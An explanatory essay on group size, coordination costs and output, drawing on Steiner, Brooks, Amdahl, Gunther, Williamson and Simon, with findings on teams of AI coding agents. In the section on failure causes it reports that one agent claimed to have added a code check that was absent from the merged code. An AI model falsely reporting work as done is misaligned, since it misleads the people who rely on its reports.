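# Group size, communication costs and the output of groups of intelligent agents

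## What a group's output is and what can reduce it

How much a group produces depends on how many members it has, how able they are, and how much of their effort goes into fitting their work together. Psychologists, economists and software engineers have studied this in human teams for about a century, and computer scientists now study it in teams of AI systems. The basic difficulty in both is that a new member adds capacity, but the others must inform the newcomer, wait for the newcomer's part and correct it when it does not fit.

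These losses can be so large that a bigger group finishes less than a smaller one. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 652 programming jobs to AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Each job asked for two compatible features in the same piece of open-source software, and the code for them usually overlapped. Sometimes one agent wrote both features, and sometimes two agents wrote one each, in separate copies of the code, and could message each other at any time. A pair's job counted as finished only if the two sets of changes merged and passed the tests for both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs finished about 25% of the jobs, roughly half the share that one agent finished alone.

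The gap was just as wide with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 of these jobs, one agent finished 26 and two agents finished 13, according to Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Relic*. Their own system had two agents work under rules that the software enforced, such as having the partner review a change before it could enter the shared code, and that pair finished 28. Its lead of two jobs over the single agent is very small. But the model was the same throughout, so the difference between 13 and 28 comes from how the agents' work was organized, not from their ability.

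### Potential output and process loss

Group size, n, is the number of members, human or artificial, who work towards a common output. Their potential output is what they could produce if their efforts combined perfectly. Net output is what remains after coordination costs, which are all the losses from having to fit work together: communication, waiting, duplicated work, and errors that one member passes on to another. One of these costs is communication overhead, the time or money that members spend exchanging information instead of producing.

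The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the distinction its usual form. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often failed to separate what groups accomplish from what they are able to accomplish. His model, which Jorgensen (1973), in *Group Size*, used to predict how well groups would answer multiple-choice questions, fits on one line:

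actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

No experiment could refute this identity, because process loss is defined as the difference between potential and actual output. The empirical task is to measure the potential. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe doing this by testing the members, or people like them, alone and then combining their results by a rule that suits the task. In their hypothetical example, four people who can each pull 100 kg alone pull 105 kg together. The group outperforms any one member but falls 295 kg short of its potential 400 kg. They also give a later version of the identity, by Hackman and Morris, which adds a term for process gains because people sometimes try harder or become more capable in a group.

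The same procedure helps interpret the result for AI pairs. Khatua and colleagues selected the jobs in which each agent could write its own feature when working alone. The pairs could potentially have completed all of these jobs, but even pairs of the best models failed about half the time. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers finished nine jobs in ten, compared with three in ten for agents. Splitting a job in two therefore does not have to reduce output by anything like half.

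Process losses have two main causes. Coordination losses occur when members do their parts but the parts do not combine well. People who brainstorm aloud together rarely produce as many ideas as the same number of people writing alone, even when duplicates count only once. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck attribute this mainly to the fact that only one person can speak at a time. A more severe case is Brooks's law, the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Motivation losses occur when members try less hard because others are there. Some expect that nobody will be able to identify their contribution, some expect that it will make no difference, and some suspect the others of slacking and refuse to do the work for them.

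Reduced effort and poor coordination both lower a group's output, so the output alone doesn't show which is responsible. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) separated the two in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, a study prompted by Ringelmann's old rope-pulling experiments. Six students clapping or shouting together produced only 40% of the sum of their individual outputs. They may have been making less effort, or their sound waves may have cancelled and their voices may have been out of step. In a second experiment, the students wore blindfolds and headphones, and on some trials a student shouted alone while believing that others were shouting too. Any drop in volume on those trials had to come from reduced effort, because there was nobody to be out of step with. Effort did drop, and real groups lost further output to poor coordination.

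The division is less clear with AI agents. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause. In 42%, an agent had received a clear account of its partner's work but acted as though that work did not exist. In 26%, the communication itself broke down, for example because an agent did not answer a direct question. The remaining 32% were broken commitments. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. A manager might call this loafing in a person. The study counts it as a failure of coordination, and no one could tell from the records which it was.

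The effect of missing information can also be mistaken for a coordination cost. *The Specification Gap* (2026) compared single agents with agents that each wrote part of a program from a full specification, and the split work scored 25 to 30 percentage points lower. But the single agents could also see the code that sets up the data, which the split agents had to guess. In a further experiment that separated the two effects, coordination accounted for 16 to 20 points and the missing code for 11 to 15.

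### Why the kind of task matters

The rule for combining individual results differs from task to task, so the effect of group size does too. Later research has heavily used three rules from Steiner's classification.

In an additive task, the group's output is the sum of what its members do. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Potential output rises in proportion to group size, and only process losses can keep actual output from doing the same.

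In a disjunctive task the group needs only one right answer, so its result depends on its best member. Solving a puzzle is the standard example. If each member has probability p of finding the answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n members finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance rises quickly with n and then flattens, because a tenth member makes a difference only if the first nine fail.

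A conjunctive task requires every member to succeed, so the weakest member limits the group's performance. A party of climbers on one rope moves at the pace of its slowest climber and reaches the summit only if all of them pass the overhang. If each of n climbers independently has probability p of passing it, the party's chance of success is pⁿ, which falls with each added climber.

| Potential with n members, each successful alone 80% of the time | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
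|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (output of one member = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Disjunctive (chance that at least one succeeds) | 80% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Conjunctive (chance that all succeed) | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |

These figures are potentials, before any process loss. A group may reject the right answer even when one of its members has found it. In a 1954 study of three-man US Air Force crews, which Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck recount, crews rejected a correct solution one time in ten when the pilot had found it and one time in three when it came from the gunner, who ranked lowest. The loss is smaller when a solution is obviously right once stated.

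Groups lose output on conjunctive tasks in a similar way. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes an eight-step calculation with one AI agent per step. The team failed in all ten runs because the agents discussed whether to round the numbers at every step or once at the end, but never agreed. The failures came from a convention between two steps that neither agent was responsible for setting, not from a weak member.

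A small test by Khatua and colleagues allows a rough check on how much of a decline in success arises simply because every agent must get its part right. On 46 jobs, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three agents 46.5% and four agents 30.0%. If each agent had its own feature to write and failures were independent, the two-agent rate implies that a single agent gets its part right about 83% of the time. Three agents should then succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below that, which suggests that agents interfered with one another more as their number grew, though the jobs came from only three sets and the calculation depends on both assumptions.

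Real work mixes these types of task. Writing the parts of a program is close to additive, finding the cause of a bug is disjunctive, and making the parts run together is conjunctive. Dividing a conjunctive task can make the weakest member less of a limit on the group, as when the strongest climber goes ahead and fixes ropes for the others.

### What AI agents pay to communicate

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the cost of running an agent is usually measured in tokens. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Everything the agent needs for its next step has to fit there, including instructions, files, messages and the results of earlier actions. In many systems, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Each subagent normally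 has its own context window.

Such agents write much faster than people do, but each agent must still process every message it receives, and the message takes up room that the work could have used. In CooperBench, each message went straight into the recipient's next prompt, and agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. The messages reduced collisions between the two sets of changes but did not measurably raise the share of finished jobs, because agents settled who would edit which lines without settling what the code on those lines should do.

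### Three meanings of "best size"

The best size for a group may mean the size with the highest total output, the highest output per member, or the highest output after subtracting the cost of the members. These can be three different sizes.

Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, had business students build a 50-piece Lego figure in randomly assigned teams of two or four. Pairs used 36.3 person-minutes on average and fours used 52.6. Those are totals of labour, so on the clock pairs took about 18 minutes and fours about 13. (Twenty of the 67 teams ran into the 30-minute limit and counted as 30 minutes, so the true averages are somewhat higher.)

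At that pace a team of four would build 4.56 figures an hour and a pair 3.30, so four is the better size for total output. The pair builds more per member, 1.65 figures an hour against 1.14. Which size is better for output minus cost depends on prices. If a figure is worth v and an hour of one person's time costs w, the pair earns 3.30v − 2w an hour and the four earn 4.56v − 4w, so the larger team earns more only when a figure is worth more than about 1.6 hours of one person's wages. An employer who wants many figures, and does not need any one of them quickly, should split the four into two separate pairs, which would build 6.6 an hour.

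A second member sometimes adds coordination work but little output. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) reports that, on complex classification tasks, pairs did not perform significantly differently from individuals with similar training, and one trained expert was more efficient than two.

With AI agents, labour cost is counted in tokens instead of wages. Du and colleagues had one agent and a team of eight build and repair software, and measured the share of requirement bundles in which every test passed. One agent completed 8.2% of the bundles using 3.4 million tokens a run, and the team completed 16.0% using 45.2 million. The team's total output was roughly double, but its token use was thirteen times as high, so the single agent produced much more per agent and per token. A second team of eight completed 14.1% with only 4.3 million tokens, which is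 more per token than the single agent. In that team, a fixed scoring formula chose the routine actions, and the system called the language model only when an action needed code or a message. Token use therefore depends on how the work is organised as well as on group size, and the best size under one way of organising it may not be the best under another.

### Three questions

The first question about any group's output is whether another member adds as much as the last one did, adds less, or reduces the total. Steiner's task types determine only how potential output changes with group size. The costs that reduce output below that potential have to be estimated from models of communication and from measurement.

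The best group size may also depend on how able the members are. Abler members might make a large group more productive or make it unnecessary. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of AI teams with separate roles, found some evidence for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was weak alone, scored 16.7 points higher as a team, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, gained only 2.2 points and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4.

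The third question is whether a very large collection of advanced AI systems would behave like a human society or like a single agent. Human institutions are the obvious comparison, and AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments in which groups mostly outperform individuals on mental tasks. It also gives reasons to distrust the analogy. Nobody can separate a person's mind from the body that runs it, or easily split it into modules and build an organisation from them. Designers of AI systems may not face either limit.

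## How communication costs grow with the number of members

How much a new member adds compared with the last one depends partly on how many colleagues the newcomer must keep informed. In a group of n members, each can pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Five members form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. A group of a hundred therefore has 110 times as many pairs as a group of ten, with only 10 times as many members.

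The number of pairs is the number of possible links between members, and a link takes no time until two people use it. Estimating lost output from the number of pairs requires an assumption about how much time each link takes.

### A time budget for each member

Suppose each member has one unit of working time, say a week, and spends a share h of it on every other member. Communication then takes h(n − 1) of the week and leaves 1 − h(n − 1) for work. If a full week of work yields a, the group's total output is

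Y(n) = a · n · (1 − h(n − 1))

Adding members raises n but shrinks the bracket. Multiplied out, the expression is a[(1 + h)n − hn²], an upside-down parabola. Its slope, a[(1 + h) − 2hn], reaches zero at

n = (1 + h)/(2h)

and this is the best size for total output.

If h = 0.01, each member spends 24 minutes of a 40-hour week communicating with each colleague. The formula gives a best size of 50.5, so groups of 50 and 51 tie for the highest output. In a group of 50, each member spends 49% of the week on communication, and the group produces 25.5 times as much as one person working alone. A group of 100 would produce only as much as one person working alone, because each member would have 1% of the week left for work.

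The model also gives the value of adding one more member. Someone who joins a group of n has 1 − hn of a week left for work, but also takes h of a week from each of the n existing members, so the net gain in output is a(1 − 2hn). With h = 0.01, the eleventh member adds 0.8 of a lone worker's output, the twenty-sixth adds half, and the fifty-first adds nothing. A manager could easily miss this, because the fifty-first member still does half a week of useful work, while the other fifty lose only 24 minutes each, which also totals half a week.

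Few groups would want to be as large as the size that maximizes total output, because output per member is highest with a single member and falls as the group grows. If each member costs half of what a full week of work yields, output minus cost is highest at about 25 members. A group of that size produces three quarters of the maximum output with half the members needed to reach the maximum.

Robert Tausworthe worked out a model of this kind for software projects in 1983. *Maximum team size before progress begins to stall* (2018), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, applies it to a team in which each member spends a tenth of their time communicating with each colleague. Total output peaks at five or six members, who together produce three times as much as one person working alone.

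The model makes strong assumptions: that every pair of members talks, that every link takes the same time, and that h stays the same however much the members produce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) disputes the last assumption, arguing that people who produce more with AI also give their colleagues more to integrate.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360, made the pair count famous among programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In it he attacked the habit of measuring software jobs in man-months, a unit that implies people and months are interchangeable. Multiplying the number of people by the number of months gives the cost of a job but doesn't measure its progress.

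Doubling the number of workers halves the time needed to reap wheat or pick cotton, where the workers need not communicate. At the other extreme, bearing a child takes nine months and can't be divided among several women. Brooks thought many software tasks were like this because debugging proceeds in sequence. Most tasks fall between these extremes, and dividing them adds training and coordination. Each worker must learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. If each part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, the coordination effort for n parts grows as n(n − 1)/2, or faster if three or four people have to meet at once. Brooks argued that in software this effort soon outweighs the time saved by dividing the work.

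The book's example is a job of twelve man-months, which three people should finish in four months. They reach the first monthly milestone only after two months. If the remaining estimates are right, nine man-months of work are left to do in two months. That requires four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the three experienced people then spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two man-months. Seven man-months remain for five people with one month to go. The team also has to divide the job into five parts instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

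The numbers given do not quite establish that. Without help, the original three would finish at the end of the fifth month. With seven man-months left at the end of the third month, five people would need another 1.4 months, so they would still finish earlier. The two plans tie only if redividing the job and the extra testing add three more man-months of work, and Brooks said only that "substantially more than 7 man-months" would remain.

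The training estimate is also open to doubt. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, called it absurd that newcomers would need a month to learn what three people had done in two months. McConnell's larger objection was to the claim that adding staff makes a late project "later". Most late projects are late because someone underestimated them, so when a project adds staff and still misses its revised date, nobody knows when it would have finished without them. McConnell accepted that in every project there is a point after which new staff do harm, but thought it came later than Brooks supposed.

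Brooks introduced his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously". Twenty years later, McConnell reports, Brooks still thought it the best "zeroth order approximation to the truth".

When a group grows, it spends time once on training newcomers and redividing the work, but communication between members takes time for as long as the group exists. A project may therefore do better with five members than with three if it starts with five, while a team of three that is nearly finished may do better not to add two more.

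### Work that has to wait

Work that cannot be divided limits a group's speed even when communication takes no time or effort. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made this argument against building machines out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and these apparently had to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Extra processors could therefore make a computer at most five to seven times as fast.

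The paper contained no equations, but the argument is now usually written as a formula, Amdahl's law. Let σ be the share of a job that has to run in sequence. If one member needs one unit of time for the whole job, n members need σ + (1 − σ)/n, and they finish it faster by a factor of

S(n) = n/(1 + σ(n − 1))

As n grows, this factor approaches 1/σ. Halving Amdahl's 40% gives σ = 0.2 and a limit of 5, the lower of the two figures in the paper. If half of a job is sequential, a group of any size needs at least half the time one member would take.

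Amdahl's law includes no communication cost, so as a group grows, its predicted output levels off but never falls. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law as an upper limit on the gains from teams of one to five AI agents. As the law predicts, teams gained most on highly divisible jobs and almost nothing on highly sequential ones.

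The ceiling also depends on the job staying the same size but, as John Gustafson pointed out in 1988, larger groups usually take on larger jobs. If the sequential part stays fixed while the divisible part grows with the group, n members do σ + (1 − σ)n times as much work as one member in the same time, and there is no ceiling. An example would be a hospital that keeps a single admissions procedure as it adds wards. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives both formulas and notes that engineers have found truly linear growth hard to achieve.

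### Waiting and mutual updating together

Neil Gunther, who analyses the performance of computer systems, had added the missing communication cost in 1993. The result, the Universal Scalability Law, gives the output of n members relative to that of one:

C(n) = n/(1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1))

With κ = 0 it is Amdahl's law. With σ = 0 as well, output simply equals n.

The two constants measure different kinds of delay. If several programmers share one machine for testing their code, only one can use it at a time, and σ measures the time the others spend waiting. Each programmer also has a copy of the code, and when one of them changes something, the other copies are out of date. Each pair of programmers must then exchange information to make their copies match, and κ measures the time these exchanges take. A second testing machine would shorten the wait for testing but not the time spent updating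 copies.

The formula comes from adding up the time that one job takes:

1/n + σ(n − 1)/n + κ(n − 1)

The first term is the work itself, which shrinks as more people share it. The second is waiting, which grows towards σ and stops there. The third is updating, which grows without limit. Gunther derived the third term from the number of pairs and compared it to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. Rearranged, the total is (1 − σ)/n + κn plus a constant, which is lowest where (1 − σ)/n² equals κ. Output therefore peaks at

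n = √((1 − σ)/κ)

For σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.0005, output peaks at the square root of 1,960, or about 44 members. The denominator is then 1 + 0.86 + 0.95, or about 2.8, so the group produces about 44 / 2.8, or nearly 16, times as much as one member. Each member spends a little over a third of its time working and divides the rest almost equally between waiting and updating. Without the updating, the same 44 members would produce nearly 24 times as much as one, and adding members would raise output further, towards a ceiling of 50 times.

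κ matters when members change things that others are using. In Gunther's examples from computing, both constants are zero for a text search that many processors share. Tasks in which processors must take turns involve waiting but no updating. Online reservation systems involve both, because two clerks must not sell the same seat. Among people, marking a pile of exam papers to an agreed key resembles the text search, and drafting one contract together resembles the reservation system.

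The formula is pessimistic. Gunther proved that it matches the output of a factory where all n machines break down at the same moment and a single repairman repairs them. If each repair takes time S, the whole batch takes nS. If each repair also takes S′ longer for every other machine in the queue, the batch takes n(S + (n − 1)S′), which contains a term in n². Machines that break down at different times wait less, and so do colleagues who don't all need the same person at once.

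Analysts estimate σ and κ by fitting the curve to measured output. In *How to Quantify Scalability*, Gunther asks for at least six measurements and warns that the fitted values do not show what to repair. He also applies the law to a kitchen that adds cooks at the last minute. Meetings of the whole staff and private talks between experienced and new cooks delay the meal.

### How the curves differ

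| Output relative to one member | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination cost | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Amdahl's law (σ = 0.02) | 4.6 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 25.3 | 33.6 |
| Universal Scalability Law (σ = 0.02, κ = 0.0005) | 4.6 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Time budget (h = 0.01) | 4.8 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 25.5 | 1.0 |

At five members the four outputs are too close for an ordinary experiment to distinguish, but at a hundred members one group produces a hundred times as much as another. Results from small teams are therefore a poor guide to which curve a large organisation follows. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), hardly anyone except Gunther has analysed the part of the curve beyond the peak.

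Output peaks and then declines as members are added in both the time budget and Gunther's Universal Scalability Law, but it declines faster in the time budget. In the time budget, each pair talks for a fixed part of every week, however much work gets done, as in weekly status meetings. At 101 members, no time is left for work. In Gunther's law, each pair has a fixed amount to exchange for every job, as in reviews of finished work. When jobs take longer, there are fewer exchanges in a week, so output declines slowly, and a hundred members produce about as much as twenty.

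### When most pairs never talk

One objection to counting every pair is that nobody in a company of 5,000 talks to all 4,999 colleagues. Even Brooks applied the pair count only to tasks in which each part must be coordinated separately with every other part.

The objection seriously weakens the time-budget model. Suppose each member deals with at most k colleagues, however large the group becomes. Once the group has more than k members, communication takes a share hk of everyone's time, and output is a·n·(1 − hk), which rises linearly with n and has no peak. With h = 0.01 and k = 10, a hundred members produce 90 times as much as one person, whereas in the original model they produce only as much as one person.

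Real groups may fall between these cases, with contacts that grow more slowly than the group does. Tausworthe's version allows for this by setting the share of time spent on communication at h(nᵅ − 1), where α = 1 gives back the basic model. The peak moves to

n = ((1 + h)/((1 + α)h))^(1/α)

With h = 0.01, the peak lies near 50 members for α = 1, near 150 for α = 0.8, and near 4,500 for α = 0.5. A peak exists for every α above zero, but a modest error in α can move it by thousands of members. In 2018, Shape of Code reported no known data on how people distribute their communication time among their colleagues.

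Records of open-source software have since supplied a partial substitute. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with teams of 2 to 1,711 developers. It linked two developers whenever one changed a line that the other had last edited. Larger teams had a smaller share of their possible links. The number of colleagues whose code a typical developer edited rose with team size up to about 50 people and then stayed roughly level. Edits are not conversations, but the pattern fits the objection's prediction that most pairs in a large team have nothing to do with each other.

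Output per developer still fell. Among teams with the same number of such contacts per developer and the same share of edits to other people's code, doubling the team size was associated with a 22% to 30% drop in average productivity. A drop of that size is too small to make total output peak, because a team twice as large still produces 40% to 56% more code.

The number of pairs cannot explain this loss, because the comparison holds the number of contacts fixed. Developers with more contacts were, if anything, more productive. Some of the loss might come from waiting for shared reviewers or releases, or from the effort of understanding a larger program. Some of it may not be a coordination cost, because Gote and colleagues counted anyone who had contributed code within a 42-week period as a team member, and large projects may attract more people who contribute once and leave.

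The argument from pairs is therefore strong for small groups whose members all work on the same thing. The AI agents that wrote overlapping features in one piece of software were such a group, since each had to coordinate with every other. For a large group, n(n − 1)/2 is an upper limit on the number of pairs that have to coordinate. It is more useful to know how many colleagues each person's work depends on and whether that number rises as the group grows.

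Communication can rise even when members seldom talk in pairs. If every member makes one change a week that everyone else has to read about, each of n members reads n − 1 notices, and the group reads n(n − 1) in total. Gunther lists this kind of broadcast among the causes of the κ term. On Operating System/360, every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which described everyone's work and grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas taught instead that programmers should see how to use one another's parts of a program but not what is inside them. Brooks called that idea a "recipe for disaster" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, but in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) he wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong."

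## How hierarchy and independent parts limit communication

A large group can keep everyone connected with few links by arranging its members in a tree, in which each person reports to one manager. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) extended the term from firms to every system made of parts within parts. With a span of 10, a firm of 1,000 workers needs 100 first-line managers, 10 managers above them and one head. Each of these 1,111 people except the head has one link upwards, which makes 1,110 links. Connecting every pair of workers directly would take 499,500 links, even without the managers.

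Nobody in this tree has more than 11 contacts, ten below and one above, however large the firm becomes. This fixed limit on contacts removes the peak from the time-budget model, but the firm has to pay the managers. A firm of N workers with span s needs (N − 1)/(s − 1) managers, or about one for every nine workers with a span of 10 and one for every four with a span of 5. An AI orchestrator and its subagents form a small tree with a single manager.

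The tree also lengthens the path between members. Two workers in different branches may be six links apart, three up to the head and three down. Each link adds delay and may change the message.

### Delay

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Roy Radner represented managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judged a network of managers by the number of processors and by the delay between receiving information and acting on the decision.

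Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, goes through the simplest case, adding up N numbers, such as the sales figures of N shops. A processor takes one step to add one number to its running total. It can send its total to another processor in no time, but the receiver needs a step to add it. P processors first share the numbers equally, which takes N/P steps. Then half of them send their totals to the other half, who add them in one step, and the remaining processors repeat this until only one total is left. That takes log₂ P steps, the number of times P can be halved before it reaches one. The whole delay is

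N/P + log₂ P

| Processors adding 1,024 numbers | Steps to add own share | Steps to combine totals | Total delay | Additions by all processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 256 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1,279 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1,535 |

Thirty-two processors finish almost 28 times as fast as one and do only 3% more work. Going from 256 processors to 512 saves just one step. Each doubling halves the time spent on the first stage but adds one step to the second, so the gain disappears when each processor has only two numbers to add. This happens at 512 processors, and doubling again would leave the delay at 11 steps. The cost also depends on whether the firm pays managers while they wait for one another. If it does, it pays for 1,184 steps with 32 managers and 5,632 with 512.

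Three years later, in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) gave the name "iron law of delay" to the rule that the shortest possible delay keeps growing with the size of the problem, even with unlimited processors. In this model the delay grows slowly. Increasing the data from about a thousand numbers to about a million raises the minimum from 11 steps to 21, though finishing in 21 steps takes half a million processors. Radner concluded that no large organisation can efficiently use all its information in every decision, so different people have to make different decisions from different information.

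The fastest network looks little like an ordinary firm. Cukrowski compares a regular tree of seven managers in three layers, which takes six steps to combine eight numbers, with a network of four managers that takes four steps. In the regular tree, the upper managers sit idle until the layer below has finished. In the faster network, every manager starts on raw data and those who finish then combine totals, so the head receives reports from managers of several ranks. Radner found that this practice, known at AT&T as skip-level reporting, was uncommon in companies. One possible reason is that the model covers only operations whose results do not depend on how the inputs are grouped, such as adding numbers or finding the largest, whereas managers who choose between projects may disagree about what they are looking for.

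Dividing decisions among divisions lets a firm act on more recent information. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models a firm that shares out a resource among shops whose needs change every period. If a central office makes every allocation for 1,024 shops, the paper's formula implies that the data are 14 periods old when the office acts. If the firm has 32 divisions of 32 shops each, a division can allocate its own share using data only 9 periods old. However, the lag in the central office's split among the divisions rises to 18 periods, and the firm does about 4% more calculation.

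The exchange lowers costs for most firms in the model, but it does not remove the limit on size. Once managers draw wages, cost per unit is lowest at a certain size, which is smaller when the shops' needs change faster. Communication is free in this version of the model, so the limit comes entirely from delay and wages.

Besides speed, specialisation is a reason to divide information among people. In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994), people absorb information faster when they handle only one kind. Suppose a manager who reads both sales and engineering reports needs ten minutes per report, while one who reads only one kind needs six. Sixty reports of each kind then take the generalist 20 hours and two specialists a combined 12 hours. The specialists save time overall if they spend less than eight hours between them informing each other. Bolton and Dewatripont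 show that efficient networks are centralised and that people in them delegate only when they are overloaded. Luis Garicano later proposed another reason for hierarchy, that experts at the top should handle only the problems nobody else can solve.

### Distortion

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that firms would have a limited size even if every employee tried to do what the head wanted. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person passed a story or a drawing on to the next. In one chain, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it. A firm's instructions and reports also pass from one person to the next. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reproduces the argument at length.

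Williamson used α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every hand-over and nobody repairs earlier losses, the fraction left after n hand-overs is αⁿ. When α is 0.9, 90% of the head's intentions remain after one hand-over, 81% after two and 73% after three. The firm of 1,000 workers has three hand-overs, so it produces only as much of what the head wants as 729 perfectly directed workers would. Williamson called this shortfall control loss.

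With each added layer, the number of workers rises tenfold but useful output rises only ninefold. Output can grow without limit, but the wage bill grows about tenfold and at some size exceeds the value of the output. The table below shows a simplified version in which everyone earns one unit of wages, a perfectly directed worker produces goods worth two units, and each manager has ten subordinates.

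| Workers | Managers | Output minus wages, 10% loss per hand-over | Output minus wages, 20% loss per hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 | 11 | 51 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 347 | −87 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 2,011 | −2,919 |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | 6,987 | −45,575 |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | −48,229 | −586,823 |

With a 10% control loss, the best size for output minus wages is 100,000 workers. If managers were unpaid, it would be a million. In Williamson's own version, managers earn more at each higher level, which makes the best size smaller. With no control loss, a firm that made money with ten workers would make more with every layer it added.

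The best size depends heavily on α, which nobody knows precisely. It is 100,000 workers if the loss is 10%, but only 100 if the loss is 20%. If the loss is 5%, it is 100 billion, more than ten times the number of people alive. The model gives a reason why firm size might have a limit, but it cannot predict that limit without a very accurate measurement of α.

Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could stop errors from accumulating from layer to layer, which would let a firm grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. But the head of a firm can send the same written instruction to all 1,000 workers, or visit the shop floor and compare the work with what she wanted. Workers may still misread the instruction, but only once instead of three times.

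Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, gets worse answers and finally cannot diagnose the problem. This is weak evidence, because the collapse did not appear in an earlier version of the simulation. It appeared after they assumed that a drop in the quality of the boss's requests causes a more than proportional drop in the quality of a subordinate's answers.

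A firm can also shorten the chain by giving each manager more subordinates. With a span of 32, two hand-overs reach 1,024 workers. If each hand-over loses 10%, 81% of the head's intentions survive instead of 73%. But each manager then has less time for each subordinate, so the loss per hand-over may rise. In this example the flatter firm does better only if that loss stays below about 15%.

Large US corporations lost layers over roughly two decades, while more managers came to report directly to the top (Rajan and Wulf, cited in Patacconi's 2009 paper *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*). Early models of delay implied that a firm in a hurry should add layers. In Patacconi's model, managers also spend time preventing their subordinates from duplicating work, and a firm under more time pressure may do better with fewer layers and more subordinates per manager if specialisation brings large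 gains.

### Dividing the work into independent parts

Most messages between people become unnecessary if their work consists of parts that hardly affect each other. A hierarchy does not reduce how much people need to tell one another.

Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. His example was a building with good insulation between its rooms and only thin partitions between the cubicles within each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Over a few hours, the other rooms have almost no effect on a room's temperature, and over several days they affect it only through their average temperatures. Simon thought departmental boundaries work much like the walls between rooms. Colleagues within a department interact constantly, while other departments need only a summary of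 what they do.

Separate parts also limit the damage from an interruption. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who each build watches of 1,000 parts. When the telephone interrupts them, any unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus puts all 1,000 parts together in a single assembly. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and then joins ten of those into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies, the same as the number of managers in the tree of 1,000 workers.

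Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch if there is a one in a hundred chance of a call while a watchmaker adds a part. His approximation roughly doubles the true ratio. Including parts added again after calls, Tempus has to add about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio near 2,000. Hora's advantage is very large by either calculation, and it comes from having points where he can stop without losing finished work.

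In 1972 David Parnas worked out how to find such parts in software by comparing two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules, or separately written pieces. The first division followed the order of processing, with one module for reading the text, another for sorting it and so on. In the second, each module contained one design decision that might later change, such as how the program stores its text, and hid it from the other modules. Changing how the program stored text meant altering every module in the first division but only one in the second. If each module had its own programmer, all of them would have to discuss the change under the first division.

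Programmers who hide such decisions still have to agree on the interface, meaning what each module accepts and returns. They also have to predict early which decisions will change. If they are wrong, the people working on either side of the interface have to renegotiate it. The AI agents that never agreed on when to round their numbers had not settled their interface.

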